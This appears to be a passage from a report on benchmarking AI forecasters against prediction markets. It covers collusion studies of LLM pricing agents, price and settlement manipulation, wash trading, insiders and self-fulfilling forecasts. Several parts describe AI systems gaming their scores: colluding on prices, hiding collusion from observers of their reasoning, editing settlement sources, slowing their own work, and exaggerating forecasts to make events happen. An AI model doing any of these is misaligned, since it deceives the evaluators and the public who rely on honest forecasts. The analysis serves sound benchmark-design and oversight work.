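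Language models can also keep prices high, at least when they act as sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had models based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices for competing products over many rounds. They instructed the "patient" models to maximise long-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
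| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| One patient model and one adaptive Q-learning program | 8% |
| Two patient models of different sizes | 21% |

This result suggests that tacit collusion is unlikely where many independent traders compete, although it comes from a pricing game rather than a market with informed traders. The risk is greater in thin markets, where two or three bots post most of the offers and could keep the spread wide. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) finds that 1% of the addresses that post offers account for 84% of the resulting volume. That 1% could still include many competitors across the whole exchange, so it is more useful to check how many independent traders post offers in each market.

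Using different AI models does not reliably prevent collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that mixed groups of AI sellers were sometimes at least as prone to collude as groups using a single model. An exchange also can't rely on reading the models' reasoning. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. The survey found few studies of AI agents trading together in live markets, so it is unknown how often they collude on real exchanges.

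## Manipulating the price, the settlement or the event

Trading programs can distort a price without anyone planning it. Because a record of beating the market attracts customers and investors, an AI system or its owner could also cheat deliberately. They could move the market price, influence the ruling on the outcome, or bring about the event itself.

The AI's owner could gain from moving the price in different ways, depending on how the test uses it. If the score is the distance between forecast and price, the owner can push the price towards the AI's forecast. If the price is the score to beat, the owner can push it away from the true probability. Suppose the price and the AI's forecast are both 50%, which is the true probability. If the owner pushes the price to 70% just before the researcher records it, the AI's expected edge rises from zero to 0.04. Doing this on 38 of 100 correctly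 priced questions would raise the average edge by 0.015, enough to hide the AIA Forecaster's deficit against liquid markets. In a trading contest, pushing up the price of contracts the AI already holds raises the apparent value of its account until the contracts settle.

### What it costs to move a price

The cost is easiest to calculate in a market run by an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises the price of YES as people buy it. One common formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. A constant b, called the liquidity, determines how much money it takes to move the price. Raising the price from p₀ to p₁ costs

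b ln((1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)).

Moving the price from 50% to 70% therefore costs 0.51b and buys 0.85b contracts. If 50% was right, those contracts are worth 0.42b on average, so the expected loss is 0.087b. With b = $10,000, the manipulator pays about $5,100 and expects to lose about $870. Manipulating 38 such markets would require about $194,000 upfront, but the expected loss would be about $33,000, which a company seeking investment might consider cheap.

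This assumes that nobody trades in the other direction. Each time other traders bring the price back to 50%, the manipulator has to spend another $5,100 and expects to lose another $870. On an exchange without a market maker, the cost depends on the offers available at that moment. In the Kalshi inflation market described earlier, $33.60 was enough to raise the lowest offer by a cent.

### Whether other traders undo the damage

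Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that manipulation can make prices more accurate. In their model, a manipulator wants the price to be close to a target that the other traders don't know. The other traders correct for the push they expect, so the average target has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the push does affect the price, but it also makes it more profitable to find out what the contract is worth. Informed traders therefore get better information, and prices can be more accurate on average than they would have been without the manipulator.

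*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes the same argument and says that laboratory and field evidence supports it. But Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, report laboratory results that challenge the view that prediction markets withstand manipulation. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues gave some traders a stake in what observers would conclude from the price, and those traders tried to manipulate it.

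In the largest field experiment, other traders reversed less than half of the manipulation within 60 days. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. They bought YES to raise the price by five points in one group, bought NO to lower it by five points in another, and left the third alone. Because they chose the direction at random, their bets contained no information, and well-informed traders should have reversed them completely. The gap between the first two groups shrank from 10 points to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

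The bets' effect on prices faded faster in active markets. Where somebody had traded in the previous 24 hours, about half of the shift disappeared within a week, compared with 19% elsewhere. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus recovered faster too, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096). This fits Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation that some traders treat the price as evidence. After a bet moves the price from 50% to 55%, a trader who had believed 50% may wrongly conclude that the bettor had new information, and an independent forecast makes that mistake less likely.

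These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and the researchers excluded any that would have cost more than 200 mana, then worth $2, to move by five points. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on informed traders who can profit from correcting the price, and hardly anyone will do research to win a share of $2. A follow-up on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars gave similar results, at an average cost of $15.72 per market. On each of the six days with complete data, prices were higher where the researchers had bought YES than where they had bought NO.

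Nobody seems to have run the experiment on a large exchange, so it is unclear how long a manipulated price would last there. Traders could make more profit by correcting it. But Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price change of a given size to last longer in such a market, because reversing it costs more and an expensive bet looks better informed.

Their results also matter for tests that score forecasts against a later price instead of the outcome, because a forecaster who can move that price can distort the score. On Manifold, enough of a five-point push to the price would remain after 30 days for an AI that wrongly said 55% to score slightly better than a correct price of 50%.

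### Fake volume

A manipulator can also make a market look busier than it is through wash trading, in which the same person or group is on both sides of a trade. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimated how common this was on Polymarket from November 2022 to October 2025. They first scored each wallet by how consistently it closed its positions before settlement. Many honest traders also do this, so the researchers then repeatedly adjusted each wallet's score towards the scores of the wallets it traded with. A wallet ended up with a high score if it consistently closed its positions early and traded mostly with wallets that did the same.

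By this method, nearly 25% of all volume looked like wash trading. The share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025, then rose to about 20% in early October.

| Type of market | Estimated fake share of all volume |
|---|---|
| Sports | 45% |
| Elections | 17% |
| Politics | 12% |
| Cryptocurrency | 3% |

Sirolly and colleagues stress that these are estimates, since nobody has a list of proven wash trades to check them against. They suspect that many of the traders hoped for free tokens, which crypto companies often give to their most active users. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time and did not verify identities, so a user could cheaply trade through many wallets.

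Wash trading can inflate a market's volume without moving its price. One of the researchers, Yash Kanoria, told Fortune (2025) that it "doesn't add liquidity or information to the market". This is a problem for AI testing because researchers often use volume to decide which markets are well priced. In the week of March 24, 2025, the estimated fake share of trading in election markets reached 95%. At that rate, a market with $100,000 of recorded trading had only $5,000 of real trading, and an AI that beat its price would have beaten a very small crowd. Fake trades may also be one reason Schwarz found no clear link between volume and accuracy in shorter markets. They are another reason to select markets by the money on offer near the midpoint, ideally measured at several random times.

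### Disputed rulings and altered sources

A wrong ruling on how a contract settles can distort a forecaster's score even if nobody manipulated the price. Most disputes begin with ambiguous wording. In June 2026, traders disagreed over a $345 million Polymarket contract on peace with Iran because its rules required a "permanent" peace and the two sides had reached only an interim agreement (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). A forecaster could have predicted the diplomacy correctly and still not have known how the contract would settle.

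UMA holders settle disputes on Polymarket by voting in proportion to their tokens, and the system doesn't stop a large holder from also betting on the result. In March 2025, the voters ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two governments had not signed one. Polymarket said the ruling contradicted its own clarification of the rules but gave no refunds. Token voting is safe only if dishonest voters would lose more on their tokens than they could win on the bet, and that becomes harder to guarantee as markets grow.

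Someone can also tamper with the source that decides the question. In November 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, whose maps of the front line in Ukraine settled some Polymarket bets, said an unauthorised edit had appeared on its map overnight. The edit showed a Russian advance that people were betting on. Other contracts depend on a private company's judgment. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) describes one about activity in wallets that the data company Arkham attributes to Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown creator of Bitcoin. Traders had challenged two proposed YES rulings, and the contract was still unsettled in early December. An AI agent that can edit web pages might find it easier to change a poorly guarded source than to improve its forecast.

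Wrong rulings do the most harm to an AI that was right when the market was unsure, which is where it could show an advantage. Suppose an event happens after an AI gave it 95% and the market gave it 90%. The AI's Brier score on the question should be 0.0025, but if the referee rules NO, it is 0.9025. In a test of 100 questions, this one error worsens the AI's average score by 0.009. Its average edge over the market falls by only 0.001, because the market's average score worsens by 0.008. If the market had given the event 50%, the edge would fall by the full 0.009, because the market's score would be the same under either ruling.

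Traders may also price in the risk of a wrong ruling. If an event has clearly happened but they expect a 20% chance of a wrong ruling, the price will be about 80%. An AI that gives 99% because it forecasts only the event has an expected edge of −0.036. Researchers can limit these problems by dropping formally disputed questions, if they set that rule in advance. Otherwise a developer could dispute whichever rulings went against its AI.

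### Insiders and people who can cause the event

Insiders make prices more accurate, but they also make the market an unfair benchmark for an AI that has only public information. Suppose public information supports a probability of 50%, but officials who know what is planned have pushed the price to 90%, the correct probability. An AI that uses public information perfectly would have an expected edge of −0.16, which is not evidence of poor judgment. An AI could also appear to have excellent judgment merely by copying the insiders' price.

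The law in this area is still developing. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main US law on derivatives covers event contracts on exchanges regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In February 2026, the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory on prediction markets after one exchange closed two cases against its own members for allegedly trading on inside information, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, is also watching for insider trading and fraud. *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports that contracts on company earnings have raised new questions about federal oversight.

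Some people can cause an outcome as well as learn it early. In October 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended an earnings call by reading out words that people had bet on hearing. He did it openly as a joke, but someone in his position could do the same quietly for money. A person who buys 25,000 contracts at 10 cents risks $2,500 and gains $22,500 if the event happens. Long shots are the most tempting because they offer the largest possible gain relative to the stake.

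An AI agent can be in the same position without trading. For example, it might forecast whether a software update will be ready by Friday while also helping to write the update. If it has given a 5% chance that the update will be ready, it can improve its score by working slowly. Causing a delay is usually easier than causing a success, so confident forecasts of failure are especially suspect when the forecaster is also doing the work.

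The worst case is a bet that rewards someone for causing harm. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that on December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a rule for deciding whether contracts related to war, terrorism, gaming or illegal activity are against the public interest. The rule will take effect 60 days after publication. The CFTC's June proposal (2026) included a test for when a contract "involves" one of these activities. The test matters because a contract on something else, such as oil prices, can also reward someone for starting a war.

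### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can change the chance of an event simply because people read it. Economists and computer scientists call such a forecast performative. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that announces the probability of a bank run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. If the AI announces p, the chance of a run becomes

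f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

An announcement p is self-fulfilling if f(p) = p, where f(p) is the chance of the event after the AI announces p. This holds at 10%, 60% and 90%, but only 10% and 90% are stable. If the AI first announces 55%, the chance becomes 53.8%, and if it keeps correcting its announcement to match, it ends up at 10%. If it starts at 65%, the chance becomes 66.0%, and the same process leads to 90%. Both final forecasts are accurate, so a calibration check could not show which one the AI should have chosen, even though one leaves the bank in far more danger.

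A proper scoring rule does not even guarantee that the AI will choose an accurate forecast. The table gives the expected Brier score for the three self-fulfilling announcements and for a false claim of certainty.

| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain. The announcement is inaccurate because it makes the run only almost certain. An announcement of 10% would have been accurate and left the bank fairly safe.

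The formula for the expected Brier score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), shows why. The score rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't change the second term, and here the event's probability, q, depends on the forecast, p. Slightly exaggerating an accurate forecast adds almost nothing to the first term, because the square of a small error is tiny. But it makes the event slightly more predictable, which lowers the second term by more. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly accurate, unless it is 0% or 100%.

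The influence need not be large. Suppose that each point added to a forecast raises the event's true chance by a fifth of a point, and that the only self-fulfilling forecast is 87.5%. Announcing 87.5% gives an expected score of 0.109. Announcing 100% raises the true chance to 90% and gives a lower, and therefore better, expected score of 0.100, so the AI benefits from announcing a forecast that is ten points too high.

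Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can be designed to make the highest-scoring forecast as accurate as desired. Such a rule must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained on it might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. For questions with three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a certain size. A more practical remedy is a training process that treats the chance of the event as fixed while adjusting the forecast. This leads to accurate forecasts, but which self-fulfilling forecast the AI reaches may depend on where it started.

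Today's AI forecasters may not exploit this, because developers usually train them on past events, which no forecast can change. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes how the behaviour could still arise. An AI that searches for the forecast with the highest expected score would find the exaggerated one. Developers who keep whichever models score best in real use could also unintentionally favour models whose forecasts influence events.

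### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes to remove the incentive by making AI forecasters compete. In his setting, a decision-maker asks what would happen under each available action and picks the action with the best forecast. Suppose action A has a 50% chance of success and action B has 25%. If a single AI with a logarithmic score forecasts honestly, the decision-maker picks A and the AI's expected score is −0.69. If the AI falsely gives A a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks B, the worse action, and the AI's expected score rises to −0.56 because B's outcome is easier to predict.

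Now suppose two AIs forecast, and each receives its own score minus the other's. If both are honest, each expects zero whichever action the decision-maker picks, so neither gains from making the outcome more predictable. If one gives A a 20% chance, the other can honestly say 50%. The decision-maker, who uses the more optimistic forecast for each action, still picks A, and the honest AI expects to outscore the other by 0.22. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium the decision-maker picks the best action and both AIs forecast its outcome honestly. He also proves that no symmetric scoring rule without this zero-sum form can guarantee this.

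He tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on an ordinary score learned to steer the choice towards predictable actions, and their forecasts for the other actions became less accurate. Networks trained on the zero-sum score did not, and switching to that score reduced the behaviour in networks that had already learned it.

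Metaculus' Peer score already has the same form, since it subtracts the other entrants' scores. But the proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. When they disagree, each has a reason to make its own forecast come true. If one AI forecasts 70% and its rival 50%, the first gains 0.34 if the event happens and loses 0.51 if it doesn't, so it would score higher by causing the event. The scheme could also fail if the forecasters are copies of one model that distort their forecasts in the same way. The scheme also covers influence through a single decision-maker, whereas thousands of savers decide whether a bank run happens.

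### Defences and their limits

The simplest protection against a manipulated price is to average it over time. If someone pushes a price up by 20 points for one hour, the average over 24 hours rises by only 0.8 points. Averaging works less well where nobody corrects the price, as on Manifold. It also favors an AI that forecasts at the end of the day, because the AI has seen news that the morning's prices don't reflect. Recording the price at a secret, random moment and asking for the forecast at the same moment avoids this bias.

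Position limits make manipulation harder by restricting how much each person can buy. In the market with b = $10,000, an account limited to $500 can move the price from 50% only to 52.4%, and reaching 70% would take 11 accounts. Limits offer little protection if one person can open as many accounts as they like, and Sirolly and colleagues found linked clusters of tens of thousands of wallets on Polymarket. Limits also restrict the people who would correct the price, since moving it back from 70% to 50% would take seven accounts.

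Both limits and surveillance therefore depend on knowing who is trading. In November 2026, the CFTC approved new reporting requirements for certain contracts in which both sides pay in full in advance (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). From January 29, 2027, exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). This should make it easier to spot one owner behind many accounts, but separate people can still agree outside the exchange to act together. Exchanges also run their own investigations, and Polymarket had looked into dozens of election-related cases before the midterms (Utah Public Radio, *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases*, 2026).

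Researchers can avoid relying on the price by collecting forecasts from a panel of skilled people and keeping them secret until the AI has answered. Nobody can copy these forecasts or shift them by trading. A manipulated price can still mislead panel members who look it up, so they should forecast before checking the markets. Secrecy also does not prevent manipulation of the ruling or the event.

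To deal with performative forecasts, an organisation could score the AI only on a random tenth of its forecasts, chosen after the AI has answered and withheld until the questions settle. The AI could then gain nothing by influencing readers, because nobody would see the scored forecasts in time to act on them. The drawback is that the AI learns to predict what happens when nobody sees its forecast. If it correctly gives a 40% chance of a fuel shortage on that basis, publishing the number could set off panic buying and raise the chance above 40%.
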